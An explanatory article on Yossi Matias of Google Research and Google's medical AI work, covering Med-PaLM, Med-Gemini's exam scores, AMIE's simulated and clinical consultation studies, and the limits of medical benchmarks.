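# Yossi Matias on AI for health: Med-PaLM, AMIE and medical AI at Google Research

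## Yossi Matias and his public account of health AI

Yossi Matias is a vice president at Google and the head of Google Research, which works on subjects ranging from algorithms and quantum computing to health, education and climate. He regularly speaks in public about the company's medical AI. Google's recordings of The Check Up, its yearly health event, include a talk by him for every year from 2022 to 2026. Much of the work he presents involves large language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text to interpret and produce language. Med-PaLM (2022) and Med-PaLM 2 (2023) were the first such models that Google adapted to answer medical questions. AMIE, short for Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer, is a research system that talks with patients, asks about their symptoms and works towards a diagnosis.

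Researchers have tested these systems in three ways. They test a model on exam questions, often from a benchmark (a fixed set of questions with known answers), and have clinicians rate its written replies. They stage consultations with actors trained to play patients from written cases. They also study real patients and products already in use, where an error can affect someone's care.

According to Google Research's profile page *Yossi Matias*, he taught computer science at Tel Aviv University and worked as a research scientist at Bell Labs before joining Google. His best-known research is on streaming algorithms, which summarize data too large to store in full. It won him the Gödel Prize, a major award in theoretical computer science. At Google, he founded the company's centre in Israel and helped lead Search for more than a decade, where his projects included Autocomplete and Google Trends.

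His division shares the medical work with Google DeepMind, the company's other large AI laboratory. Schaekermann of Google Research and Karthikesalingam of Google DeepMind signed *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* (2026), which reports on AMIE's trial run in a clinic. In Google's health impact report (2025), Karen DeSalvo, then chief health officer, signed the opening message, executives from Search, YouTube and Fitbit wrote about their products, and Matias wrote the page on AI research, where he calls both laboratories "our teams". He is less prominent in the scientific papers. The 2026 report on AMIE in *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal, has more than thirty other authors, so its wording is weak evidence of what Matias thinks. The posts he signed alone are much better evidence.

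### The 2024 post

Matias (2024), in *Our progress on generative AI in health*, begins with products, chiefly MedLM, a family of models built on Med-PaLM 2 that Google offers to healthcare organisations. The first research result he reports is that a version of Google's Gemini model, fine-tuned for medicine (trained further on medical material), scored 91.1% on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. He then describes early results in drafting radiology reports, which he calls "a step-change in our medical AI capabilities", though he adds that this work is still in the research phase. For a planned Fitbit coaching model, he again cites test performance, this time on practice tests resembling a certification exam in sleep medicine.

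Matias discusses AMIE last. He explains that the consultations were simulated by text with patient actors, and that primary care clinicians did the same consultations for comparison. AMIE was rated on par with the clinicians or higher on qualities such as diagnostic accuracy and empathy. He says the next step is a test with a healthcare organisation under "oversight from medical professionals". He hopes to learn how such a system could support clinical conversations, and how clinicians and patients perceive its use. He does not say the test will examine whether patients get better diagnoses or recover sooner.

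Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston ran that test with Google, enrolling patients from April to November 2025. Matias's colleagues published an account of it in March 2026, two years after his post. Schaekermann (2026) announced the journal version that October in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*.

### The magic cycle

On his signed page in the February 2025 health report, Matias describes a "golden age" for research and a "magic cycle" between research and real-world impact. In this cycle, a research breakthrough becomes a tool that people use, and its use turns up problems that prompt new research. He says the cycle is getting shorter and taking in more fields. He writes mostly about the move from laboratory to clinic. He touches on the other direction, from clinic back to research, when he remarks that Google has learned to work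 alongside healthcare providers so that its tools meet real clinical needs.

His example is eye screening. At a clinic in Thailand, he watched patients receive results for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, in under two minutes. He told the same story to an Israeli technology news site in mid-2026, in the interview CTech's *Head of Google Research*. He said there that Google's paper on detecting diabetic eye disease from retinal images was ten years old, and that he had visited the clinic, in Bangkok, about two and a half years before the interview. The visit therefore came some seven years after the paper, though patients may well have used the system earlier. Unlike AMIE, a screening system reads one type of image and looks for a short list of findings, while a conversation about symptoms can cover anything the patient raises. Success in eye clinics has given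 Google experience of working with health services, but it is poor evidence that a conversational system is safe.

Whether the cycle is getting shorter depends on what counts as impact. Google moved very quickly with Med-PaLM 2, announcing it in March 2023 and offering MedLM by the end of that year. AMIE was announced in early 2024, but a study of it in a clinic was not published until 2026, and that study tested feasibility at a single clinic. Matias has a good case if impact means that customers can use a model, but evidence from patient care has come more slowly.

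A week after speaking at the Lake Nona Impact Forum, a global health meeting, he returned to the theme in Google's post *Advancing healthcare and scientific discovery with AI*. Google's *Health research publications* lists it under his name with the date 4 March 2025. The post explains most fully what he means by access and personalisation. Access covers health information for anyone who searches for it and medical tests for people who live far from a specialist. Google's partners in India and Thailand aim to provide 6 million free screenings for diabetic retinopathy over the next decade, and Apollo Radiology International plans another 3 million in India for tuberculosis, lung cancer and breast cancer. Personalisation means care that draws on a person's own scans, records and sensor readings. His examples include Med-Gemini (the research models behind the 91.1% score, which he cites again)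 and a model that turns data from wearable devices into advice on sleep and fitness. AMIE also fits this category, as a possible "conversational diagnostic partner" in clinics.

Matias addresses responsibility in a single sentence near the end, where he writes that Google will pursue the opportunity "responsibly", collaborate with global partners and continue sharing its research. Outsiders can check whether Google keeps to the partnerships and publication. But he does not specify an error rate that would keep a system out of clinics or say who could order its withdrawal.

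Matias writes more cautiously about language models in direct care, where he mostly uses "could", "potential" and "exploring", than about products and global health. He writes without hedging that MedLM and a companion search tool are "helping patients receive the precise care they need", and he states in one heading that AI is improving health outcomes globally. Under that heading he counts planned screenings and people reached, but gives no measured outcome, such as cases of blindness prevented or cancers treated earlier. His March 2025 post still called AMIE a research system but left out the patient actors and medical oversight he had mentioned in 2024.

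Other Google texts state the conditions and are more cautious than the March 2025 post. An unsigned passage on AMIE in Google's health report, on the page after Matias's, says the system should remain "safe and supervised by a responsible clinician". Two 2026 papers that list Matias as an author, one on how AMIE handles illness over several visits and one on a version that consults by video, both call for further research before real-world use.

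The cycle remained his theme. Google lists his post of 23 October 2025 as *Google Research: accelerating scientific breakthroughs to real-world impact*, and he called his talk at The Check Up on 17 March 2026 "The Magic Cycle of Research". In it he presented AMIE, Google Earth AI (a family of models for geographic data) and progress in putting research into use. The same day, two senior colleagues, Hassidim and Chou (2026), wrote in *Google Research at The Check Up* that the pace of AI research was "staggering" and that their sense of responsibility "remains steadfast".

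Matias described one breast cancer screening result with less qualification in an interview than in print. In *How AI can improve breast cancer detection in the UK*, Matias and Shetty (2026) presented research with Imperial College London and the National Health Service as showing AI's "potential" to detect 25% of interval cancers that conventional methods had missed. Interval cancers are those found between two rounds of screening, after a clear result. In the CTech interview a few months later, Matias said the study showed that AI "helps identify" 25% of the cases that human experts missed. The word "potential" matters because software that marks a suspicious spot on an image helps a patient only if a radiologist then acts on the mark.

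The interview also contains his strongest public statement on checking results. "Validation is essential to ensure reliable science," he said, and he wanted no cracks in the scientific method. He was talking about AI that generates hypotheses for researchers, and neither AMIE nor Med-PaLM came up. Asked whether AI can cure all diseases, he answered, "That is our goal," though he had acknowledged earlier in the interview that there is still a long way to go. He expects doctors to keep their role, with AI to "empower" them.

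### Trust and benchmarks

A 2026 commentary that Matias co-wrote sets a stricter standard for medicine than anything in the posts. Google Research lists it as a publication of both Matias and Avinatan Hassidim, a vice president of research in the same division. They write that trust in clinical AI "cannot be benchmarked into existence" and has to be earned in rigorous prospective studies in real clinical settings, where the hardest lessons often concern "the humans and systems around the ..." rather than the technology.

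The argument has two parts, which need different support. One concerns what a test score can establish. An exam question gives the relevant facts clearly and has one right answer, whereas patients leave things out, misremember their medicines and raise a second complaint as they leave. A high score shows that a model can produce the right answer once it has the facts. Trust depends on whether a doctor or patient should act on the model's output on an ordinary working day, which no number of exam questions can settle. A prospective study comes closer because its investigators plan it in advance, follow participants over time and have to define failure before they know how many failures there will be.

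The other part is an empirical claim about where things go wrong, and AMIE's own record has examples. In the clinic study, doctors returned surveys for 60 visits and had read AMIE's transcript beforehand in 44 of them. A good summary does not help a doctor who has not opened it. The 2026 paper on video consultations acknowledges that a text system limits patients who cannot describe their symptoms in writing. Better answers to exam questions would fix neither problem, because the first depends on clinic routine and the second on who the patients are. A research team discovers such problems by going into a clinic.

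Benchmarks are still useful. They are inexpensive to run, anyone can repeat them, and they can include rare and dangerous conditions that would probably never come up in a study of a hundred patients. A model that fails basic medical questions should not reach a clinic. A prospective design does not prove much by itself. Without a comparison group, a prospective study can show that a system ran without serious trouble, but showing that patients did better because of it requires a randomised controlled trial, which assigns participants by chance to the AI or to ordinary care.

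The commentary is probably not a change of mind. Although Matias had twice given the 91.1% score a prominent place, he had already named a supervised test in a healthcare organisation as the next step in 2024. The commentary adds an explicit ranking of evidence. By its standard, neither the exam score he publicised nor a good result with patient actors can earn trust in clinical use.

### Hallucination and expressed uncertainty

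A second 2026 paper on his list bears on an assurance about accuracy that Matias gave in the March 2025 post on Google's blog. He wrote that the company's research into medical factuality "ensures" that health content from language models is "as reliable and grounded in factual sources as possible". He gave no error rate, and the words "as possible" leave the strength of this apparent guarantee open. The sentence would be true of a model that erred once in a thousand answers, or even once in ten, provided nobody knew how to do better.

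In the 2026 paper, whose abstract appears on his Google Research page, Matias and his co-authors write that leading models still hallucinate, or present false statements as fact, when they work without external tools such as a search engine. This happens even on simple factual questions with clear answers. They attribute most of the recent gains in accuracy to models having stored more facts. Models have improved much less at distinguishing what they know from what they do not know, which the authors conjecture is inherently difficult.

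If the conjecture is right, refusing to answer prevents errors but also withholds many correct answers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. Of the 50 answers it is more confident in, 45 are right and 5 wrong; of the other 50, 35 are right and 15 wrong. Withholding every low-confidence answer would prevent 15 errors, but it would also discard 35 correct answers and leave 5 errors in place. Withholding more would prevent more errors, but the model would then hardly answer anything.

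They address this by redefining a hallucination as a confident error, meaning wrong information given without suitable qualification. They propose that models express "faithful uncertainty", so that the wording of an answer should convey as much doubt as the model has internally. In the example, the model would answer all 100 questions but hedge on the 50 weaker answers. Of those, the 35 correct answers would stay available and the 15 wrong ones would carry a warning. Only the 5 confident errors would still count as hallucinations. In systems that can look things up, the same awareness of uncertainty would determine when to search and which results to trust.

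None of this refutes the 2025 assurance outright. The paper deals with general factual questions, not medical ones, and its finding about leading models covers them only without tools, whereas Matias was writing about content grounded in sources. But a system with access to sources still has to recognise when it needs to look something up. The paper also supports a more modest promise than the post made, since its authors expect errors to continue and want the reader to get a warning.

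A warning's usefulness depends on who receives it. A doctor who reads that a rash is possibly shingles, with low confidence, can examine the skin, while a patient reading the same sentence at home has to decide whether to wait until Monday to see a doctor.

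## Exam questions and expert ratings of written answers

The 91.1% score that Matias has cited twice comes from MedQA, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Google's researchers have reported MedQA scores for Med-PaLM, Med-PaLM 2 and Med-Gemini. *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (Saab, Tu et al., 2024) gives a sample question about a 20-year-old woman with heavy periods. She has always bruised easily, and her mother had the same trouble. Her platelet count is normal, but her blood takes slightly too long to clot in one of two clotting tests. The model must pick the most likely cause from haemophilia A, lupus anticoagulant, protein C deficiency and von Willebrand disease. Haemophilia A is unlikely in a woman, and lupus anticoagulant and protein C deficiency cause unwanted clots, not bleeding. That leaves von Willebrand disease, the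 most common inherited bleeding disorder.

The MedQA score is the percentage of 1,273 test questions on which the model's choice matches the answer key. Random guessing among four options would score about 25%. Answers get no extra credit for good reasoning, and every question counts the same.

### Med-PaLM

For the first of the three models, *Large language models encode clinical knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, 2023) introduced MultiMedQA, a wider benchmark made up of seven question sets. Four are multiple-choice: a set from Indian medical entrance exams, a set with yes, no or maybe answers based on a research abstract, the medical and biology parts of a general knowledge test, and MedQA. The other three contain questions from the public that need written answers. The researchers compiled one of these themselves from 3,173 common web searches, such as "How serious is atrial fibrillation?"

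Flan-PaLM, a general-purpose model without the medical tuning that produced Med-PaLM, scored 67.6% on MedQA, the paper's main exam result. *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2023) gives Med-PaLM's score as 67.2%. Both scores are above the pass mark, which Google Research puts at 60%, and the best earlier model scored 50.3%.

Flan-PaLM reached its score by working through each question 11 times and giving the most common answer. In a separate test, the researchers used 41 attempts per question and used agreement among them to measure confidence. When the model withheld the 45% of answers with the lowest confidence, 82.5% of the rest were correct. On the full test set, that would cut wrong answers from roughly 410 to 120 but also withhold about 280 correct ones.

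Flan-PaLM's written answers were much weaker than its exam score suggested. Clinicians judged that only 61.9% of them agreed with scientific consensus. To improve them, the researchers developed a method called instruction prompt tuning, which works as follows:

1. Five clinicians wrote exemplary answers to a sample of the public's questions and discarded unsuitable examples, which left 65.
2. The researchers froze Flan-PaLM, so that none of its 540 billion parameters could change.
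3. They put a block of random numbers in front of each input. The model processes these numbers as it would process words, although they spell nothing, and then reads the ordinary instructions and the question.
4. They adjusted the block, and nothing else, until the frozen model gave the clinicians' answers a higher probability.

To produce Med-PaLM, training adjusted the block of numbers *P* to minimize −log Pr(*y* | *P*, *x*) across the examples, where *x* is the instructions and question and *y* is the clinician's answer.

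A panel of clinicians wrote answers to 140 of the public's questions. Nine other clinicians then rated these answers and those from both models, without knowing where each came from.

| Share of answers that raters judged to | Flan-PaLM | Med-PaLM | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| agree with scientific consensus | 61.9% | 92.6% | 92.9% |
| risk leading to harm | 29.7% | 5.9% | 5.7% |
| contain wrong or inappropriate material | 16.1% | 18.7% | 1.4% |
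| omit important information | 47.6% | 15.3% | 11.1% |

Med-PaLM looks as good as the clinicians on consensus and harm, but its answers contained wrong or inappropriate material about 13 times as often, and the tuning had made this slightly worse. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the tuning led the model to write more detailed answers, which omit less but have more room for mistakes. The raters may have considered most of those mistakes harmless. However, the 5.9% harm rate represents only about eight of 140 answers, each rated by a single clinician. The researchers describe the harm ratings as subjective estimates because the study did not specify who would use the answers or in what setting. Five raters without medical training found 80.3% of Med-PaLM's answers helpful, compared with about 91% of the clinicians'.

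### Med-PaLM 2

Med-PaLM 2 used a stronger base model, PaLM 2. This time the researchers fine-tuned the model itself on training questions from five of the MultiMedQA sets, instead of learning only a block of numbers to put in front of the input. They also replaced the simple vote with ensemble refinement, in which the model first writes 11 explanations, each with an answer. It then reads all 11 and writes a refined answer. It repeats this second step 33 times and gives the most common result, so a well-argued minority answer can win, unlike in a simple vote. The model scored 79.7% with a few worked examples in the prompt, 83.7% with voting and 85.4% with ensemble refinement.

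The published score was higher still, at 86.5%. Singhal, Tu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Toward expert-level medical question answering with large language models* that it came from a version fine-tuned only on MedQA, separate from the one they had prepared for the public's questions. For both generations, then, the best exam score and the best-known ratings of written answers came from different models. The 86.5% was only about five questions ahead of an unreleased version of GPT-4, which scored 86.1%.

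A model could also score well because the test questions were in its training data. The researchers searched PaLM 2's training text for long passages matching the MedQA questions and found matches for only 12 of the 1,273. A search for shorter passages found matches for about 11%, but the model did not do significantly better on those questions. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain most of the score.

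Physicians compared Med-PaLM 2's answers to 1,066 questions from the public side by side with answers written by other physicians, without knowing which was which. They preferred the model's answers on eight of nine criteria, including reasoning, omissions and likelihood of harm, and judged that its answer better reflected medical consensus in 72.9% of cases. They rated the physicians' answers better on the ninth criterion, inaccurate or irrelevant content.

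Length may explain part of this pattern. On the smaller set of 140 questions, Med-PaLM 2's median answer was 794 characters long, and the physicians' was about 338. Longer answers leave out less but have more room for error, and the model did better than the physicians on omissions and worse on errors. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that length may have helped the model. They also note that the physicians wrote for an imagined lay reader, with no particular patient or clinical situation in mind. The study did not let the model or the physicians ask follow-up questions, as a doctor could with a real patient.

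The researchers also wrote 240 adversarial questions, meant to draw out harmful or biased answers. The questions covered subjects such as suicide, drug use, medical misinformation and racial bias in formulas for kidney function, and 182 of them focused on health equity. Physicians rated 90.6% of Med-PaLM 2's answers as having a low risk of harm, compared with 79.4% for Med-PaLM. The researchers warn against treating this test as a comprehensive assessment of safety or bias.

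The last test came closest to clinical practice. Three clinicians chose 20 questions that specialists at Stanford had sent to a consultation service while treating patients. Med-PaLM 2 drafted an answer, split it into separate claims, searched the web for evidence on each and summarised what it found. It then wrote a new answer from those summaries without seeing its draft, so that a mistake in the draft would not influence the final version. Specialists preferred this answer to a generalist physician's 65% of the time, while generalists had no clear preference. Both groups preferred a specialist's answer to the model's about 60% of the time. With only 20 questions, the test could easily have missed an uncommon but dangerous error.

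### Med-Gemini and its 113 wrong answers

Med-Gemini could search the web during the exam, but did so only when its uncertainty about an answer was high. To measure this uncertainty, the researchers had it attempt each question several times and calculated the Shannon entropy of its answers, *H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*, where *pᵢ* is the share of attempts that chose option *i*. If nine of ten attempts agree, the entropy is about 0.47 bits, while an even split among four options gives the maximum of 2 bits. When the entropy exceeded a set threshold, the model wrote three search queries to help resolve the disagreement, added the results to its prompt and tried again, for up to four rounds.

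Searching raised the score from 87.2% to 91.1%, a gain of about 50 questions. Doctors can look things up at work, but candidates in a real licensing exam cannot, so the score with search is not comparable with theirs. That score was 0.9 percentage points above the best published result for GPT-4. The margin of error on a test of this size is about 1.6 points either way, so the ranking could easily reverse on a fresh set of questions.

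A score of 91.1% means 1,160 right answers and 113 wrong ones. Saab and colleagues had at least three US physicians recheck every question and judged 7.4% unfit because they lacked information such as a figure, had a wrong answer in the key or allowed more than one right answer. Without those questions the score rises to 91.8%, with about 97 errors, so faulty questions account for only about 16 of the original 113.

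MedQA counts every wrong answer equally, however serious the error. If the model had chosen haemophilia A in the question about the young woman, a doctor would still be looking for a bleeding disorder, and further blood tests could correct the mistake. If it had chosen lupus anticoagulant, a doctor who trusted it might consider a blood thinner for a patient who already bleeds too much. Two models could each make 113 errors, one mostly on textbook details and the other on emergencies, and get the same score.

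The score also doesn't show whether anyone would notice an error. A haematologist would see at once that a clotting condition does not fit this patient, but the patient might not, particularly if the explanation was fluent and otherwise correct. Specialists can miss errors too. In August 2025 The Verge reported that a Google research paper on Med-Gemini included a sample brain scan report naming the "basilar ganglia", a structure that does not exist. The name combines the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, with the basilar artery. The paper had dozens of authors, but an outside neurologist, Bryan Moore, pointed out the mistake. Google corrected its blog post and replied that the term was a common mis-transcription of "basal" which the model had learned from its training data, and that the meaning of the report was unchanged. That explanation of the error's origin is plausible,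 but a reader who trusts the report cannot tell a harmless slip from one that sends a doctor to the wrong part of the brain.

### Medical benchmarks in 2026

All three models are now outdated, and MedQA has little room left to measure improvement. The physicians' recheck suggested that the answer key is wrong for about 2.9% of the questions, or some 37, so a doctor who answered every question correctly would score about 97%. As models approach that score, a larger share of their remaining errors are mistakes in the test.

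Google's researchers never presented exam scores as proof that a model was ready for patients. Saab and colleagues call performance on such tests "far from indicative of real-world utility". Outside critics object mainly to how heavily the field has relied on exam questions. *Clinical AI Has Boomed* (Handler, 2026) summarises a report from a network of Stanford and Harvard researchers, which cites a review of more than 500 studies of medical AI. Nearly half of the studies used exam-style questions, and only 5% used real patient data. Very few measured whether a model detected its own uncertainty, and fewer still examined bias.

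One experiment in the report casts doubt on whether a high score even shows good reasoning. Researchers replaced the correct option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the other answers". In the bleeding question, this phrase would replace von Willebrand disease, and anyone who had ruled out the other three conditions would still get it right. Leading models did much worse on the altered questions, in some cases losing more than a third of their accuracy, which suggests that they had partly relied on recognising a familiar answer. The size of the drop may be different for models released since.

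Other researchers have built tests that look more like clinical work. In some, models find information and place orders in a simulated patient record. Others use thousands of realistic patient conversations that physicians grade. An error on MedQA shows a developer little more than which wrong option the model chose. Handler writes that failures on the newer tests are more informative, for example when a model loses track of context or confidently follows a wrong lead, and that models designed to reason step by step do better on them.

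Ruhrberg Estévez, Ferber and colleagues (2026), in *How to benchmark medical AI agents*, take this further for agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out a series of steps. They argue that benchmarks should assess clinical reasoning, the safety of the process and the use of resources as well as the final output. An agent might diagnose the young woman correctly, but only after ordering a CT scan she did not need and overlooking a drug allergy in her record. It would get full marks on MedQA, but a benchmark of the kind they propose would have to penalise both errors. Such a test is harder to build because doctors often disagree about which investigations a patient needs, so a simple answer key is not enough.

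### The Personal Health Agent

Google's Personal Health Agent gives advice based on a person's own data. *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent*, a 2025 paper that appears to be an earlier account of the same system, describes three specialised agents that share the work. One analyses readings from wearable devices, another interprets them using medical knowledge and health records, and the third coaches the user and helps them set goals. If someone asked why they felt tired, the first might find that they had been sleeping an hour less since March, the second might check whether a new medicine could be responsible, and the third might suggest an earlier bedtime.

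*Google's health AI agent tops Gemini but carries safety gaps* (Diaz, October 2026) reports on a *Nature* study of the agent. The agent did better than plain Gemini on personal health tasks, but 17% of its summaries had safety gaps. The comparison with Gemini fairly tests whether the specialised design helps, but it cannot show whether users make better decisions than they would with a doctor's advice, or with none.

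Like the count of 113 wrong answers, the 17% figure doesn't measure severity, since a gap could be a missing reminder to see a doctor or an overlooked sign of heart trouble. It is still high for something people might consult regularly. If gaps occurred at random, someone who read one summary a week would be slightly more likely than not to encounter at least one gap within four weeks.

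## Simulated consultations with patient actors

In a consultation, unlike in a MedQA question, the clinician has to draw out the patient's history. Medical schools test this skill with the Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE). Students go through a series of stations, often 8 to 12, and at many of them interview an actor playing a patient from a written case. Examiners mark every student against the same criteria.

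Google's researchers adapted the OSCE to compare AMIE with practising doctors. Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, set the pattern for the later studies:

1. An actor plays the same case twice by text chat, once with AMIE and once with a primary care provider (PCP), the clinician a patient sees first for general complaints. All the PCPs in these comparisons were doctors unless noted. Chance decides the order, and the actor does not know which is which.
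2. After each chat, which lasts 20 minutes at most, the actor rates the conversation. AMIE or the doctor submits a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of three to ten conditions that could explain the symptoms, and a management plan, which sets out tests, treatments and follow-up.
3. Three specialists in the relevant field rate both consultations in random order, without knowing which was AMIE's. They have the case file, including the correct diagnosis.

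Random order matters because an actor may tell the story better the second time. Raters may mark a reply differently if they know a machine wrote it, so the researchers blinded them and instructed both the doctors and AMIE not to reveal whether they were human.

The study used 159 cases, 20 primary care physicians and 20 patient actors, with both groups split evenly between India and Canada. Its 33 specialist raters came from India, North America and the UK.

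### How Google trained AMIE

The researchers built the first AMIE on PaLM 2, the model underneath Med-PaLM 2. They had transcripts of 98,919 consultations in US clinics and used 90% of those between a doctor and a patient for training, along with exam questions, written answers and summaries of hospital notes. But the transcripts covered only 168 conditions and reasons for visits, and they were full of slang and interruptions. The researchers therefore generated more consultations by having copies of AMIE talk to each other. The preprint, Tu, Palepu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI*, gives the instructions for each copy. The process works as follows:

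1. **Patient history.** For each condition, a search engine retrieves 60 passages about who gets it, its symptoms and its treatment. PaLM 2 discards irrelevant passages, and AMIE writes a fictional patient's history from the rest.
2. **Conversation.** One copy of AMIE answers as the patient. Another, which has not seen the history, asks questions as the doctor, at most two at a time. A third decides when the conversation is over.
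3. **Critique.** A fourth copy, which has the correct diagnosis, criticises the doctor's replies for lack of empathy, repetition, factual errors and questions that lead nowhere. Its criteria also say that the replies should not reveal that the doctor is a chatbot.
4. **Revision.** The AI doctor starts again with the same AI patient, using the criticism and the earlier conversation. It does this twice. The researchers filter out conversations that miss the correct diagnosis.
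5. **Further training.** The researchers fine-tune AMIE to predict the next turn in the remaining conversations. The new version then goes through the whole process again.

Each round produced 11,686 conversations about 5,230 conditions. AMIE could therefore practice on far more diseases than the clinic transcripts covered, but it had largely written the patients itself. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that these patients did not cover the full range of backgrounds and personalities. In a separate test with AI patients, AMIE's diagnoses were less accurate when the patient had low English literacy.

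In a live chat, AMIE goes through three steps before each reply. First it summarises what the patient has said, updates its differential diagnosis, lists missing information, and assesses its confidence and the urgency of the case. Next it drafts a reply, usually asking another question or, if necessary, advising the patient to go to an emergency department. Finally it revises the draft to remove factual errors and repetition and to show empathy.

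### Diagnostic accuracy and typed chat

The main measure was top-*k* accuracy, the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis appears among the first *k* conditions on the list. AMIE was significantly more accurate than the doctors for every *k* from 1 to 10. AMIE's longer lists gave it an advantage, since it always gave ten conditions while the doctors gave 5.4 on average. But it was also more accurate at *k* = 1 (p = 0.0017), where list length makes no difference.

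To find out where this lead came from, the researchers gave AMIE the transcripts of the doctors' consultations. According to an automated rater, AMIE's diagnoses from these transcripts were about as accurate as those from its own chats, and more accurate than the doctors'. The doctors had evidently asked good enough questions, but AMIE had made better use of the answers. A system like this might therefore be useful for giving a second opinion on a doctor's consultation, although the study did not test that.

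Specialists rated AMIE higher than the doctors on 30 of 32 criteria, and patient actors rated it higher on 25 of 26. These counts make the lead look broader than it was, because most of the criteria concerned empathy and communication and probably overlapped. The specialists found no significant difference on two criteria that bear directly on safety: whether AMIE and the doctors referred patients appropriately for more urgent or in-person care, and how often they made up information.

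Typed chat probably put the doctors at a disadvantage. Doctors rarely take a history by live messaging, and those in the study had only two practice sessions, whereas Google had trained AMIE for this format. AMIE's replies were also longer and more structured, which Tu and colleagues suggest may have made it seem that more time had gone into them. This could explain much of the gap in empathy. It explains the gap in diagnosis less well, since AMIE diagnosed better than the doctors even from the doctors' own chats.

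The mix of cases is a separate problem. Most diagnostic work in primary care is ruling disease out, but only three of the preprint's 149 scenarios involved no disease. For the journal version, the researchers added ten in which the patient had no worrying new diagnosis. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system wrongly suspects serious illness in 10% of healthy patients. It would raise one or two false alarms in the study's 13 or so healthy cases, but 95 among 1,000 clinic patients, 950 of them healthy. Each false alarm could lead to needless worry and tests.

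### Illness over several visits

In *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, Liévin, Palepu and colleagues (2026) tested AMIE and 21 primary care physicians on 100 cases, each with three visits by text chat. Between visits the patient's symptoms changed, test results arrived and treatments worked or failed.

This version, built on Gemini 1.5 Flash, had two parts. One talked with the patient, and the other had up to a minute to work out a management plan. The planning part could draw on 627 clinical guidelines, too many for the model to read at once, so it searched their titles and summaries, selected about six documents and read them in full. It then drafted four plans and merged them into one, citing a guideline for its recommendations. The doctors could consult the same guidelines.

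Panels of three specialists rated the plans after each visit. The table gives the percentage of plans they rated favourably, with AMIE's figure first.

| Criterion | Visit 1 | Visit 2 | Visit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall plan appropriate | 95 / 72 | 96 / 80 | 98 / 81 |
| Treatments appropriate | 87 / 66 | 90 / 62 | 94 / 71 |
| Treatments sufficiently precise | 96 / 62 | 95 / 65 | 95 / 67 |
| Tests sufficiently precise | 98 / 87 | 99 / 82 | 98 / 82 |

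A precise plan includes the antibiotic, dose and duration, not just an instruction such as "prescribe an antibiotic". The doctors had to type their plans as free text. In a clinic, ordering software would prompt them for a dose, so the gap in precision might well be smaller there.

Liévin and colleagues conclude that AMIE's management reasoning was "non-inferior" to the doctors', meaning that it was not worse by more than a margin fixed in advance. The test uses the confidence interval for AMIE's score minus the doctors' score, which is the range of differences compatible with the data. If the margin were 5 points, the whole interval would have to lie above −5. An interval from −3 to +6 would pass, but one from −11 to +7 would fail because AMIE could be 11 points worse.

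The article's main text and methods specify no margin, and the statistical tests they report are for differences. Failing to find a difference does not show that two groups are about equally good. This matters little for the criteria in the table, where AMIE was ahead, usually by a lot, but it matters for avoiding inappropriate tests at the third visit, where AMIE scored 88% and the doctors 90%. A rough calculation that treats the two sets of ratings as independent gives an interval of about −11 to +7 percentage points for the difference between AMIE and the doctors, so the data cannot rule out that AMIE orders noticeably more needless tests. In Google's announcement, Schaekermann (2026) wrote that AMIE "matched clinicians" in overall management reasoning, which is reasonable for the plans as a whole.

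The test also suited a system designed to follow guidelines. The researchers based each case on a pair of British guidelines, included the relevant documents in the collection and made agreement with guidelines one of the criteria. The doctors worked in Canada and India, where they may have used other guidance. They probably benefited, though, from being able to reread earlier chats and from having visits only a day or two apart, even when the story skipped weeks.

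### The RxQA medication test

For the same study, the researchers created RxQA, a benchmark of 600 multiple-choice questions about medicines. Gemini drafted the questions from US and British drug formularies (reference works on medicines and their use), and pharmacists revised them and rated their difficulty. Three PCPs in each country answered the questions for comparison with AMIE. In the open-book condition, they received the relevant drug information, while AMIE had to find it.

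| Questions | AMIE | PCPs |
|---|---|---|
| Easier, closed book | 52.8% | 46.5% |
| Easier, open book | 73.8% | 67.4% |
| Harder, closed book | 50.6% | 41.5% |
| Harder, open book | 57.9% | 47.8% |

Only the differences on the harder questions were statistically significant. Even with the formularies available, AMIE got more than a quarter of the easier questions wrong and over two fifths of the harder ones. The researchers had chosen questions that Gemini could answer only when given the drug information, so these are not error rates for everyday prescribing. In practice, pharmacists and ordering software would also catch some mistakes.

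Newer general-purpose models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, scored about as well as AMIE on RxQA when they received the drug information directly. The preprint, *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2025), came out 15 months before the journal article, so AMIE's underlying model was old by the time the article appeared. In simulations with Gemini 2.5 Flash, AMIE's added structure for conversations brought little or no improvement. Newer base models may already have much of what Google had to engineer for the older one.

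### Review by a physician

In the studies described so far, AMIE gave its advice directly to the patient actor. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested a version that takes the history without giving individual medical advice, which a separate component removes from its messages. AMIE then drafts a clinical note and a message to the patient. An experienced PCP, who is responsible for the advice, can edit or approve the message or replace it with a follow-up consultation. In 60 scenarios, the researchers compared AMIE with early-career PCPs and with a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, all working under the same rules. After review, an automated rater found the correct diagnosis at the top of AMIE's list in 81.7% of cases, compared with 53.3% for the PCPs and 63.3% for the other group. Vedadi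 and colleagues say the design probably underestimates clinicians, who are not used to taking a history without giving advice. The reviewing doctors approved AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of cases, and they consistently corrected invented details. Their edits did not significantly improve the diagnoses or plans overall, and made the diagnosis worse in 21.7% of AMIE's cases.

### Video consultations

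Saab, Freyberg and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning*, had already let patient actors send photos, heart tracings and documents in a chat, though the PCPs still had to type. Specialists rated AMIE above the PCPs on 29 of 32 general criteria and on seven of nine criteria for handling the material the actors sent.

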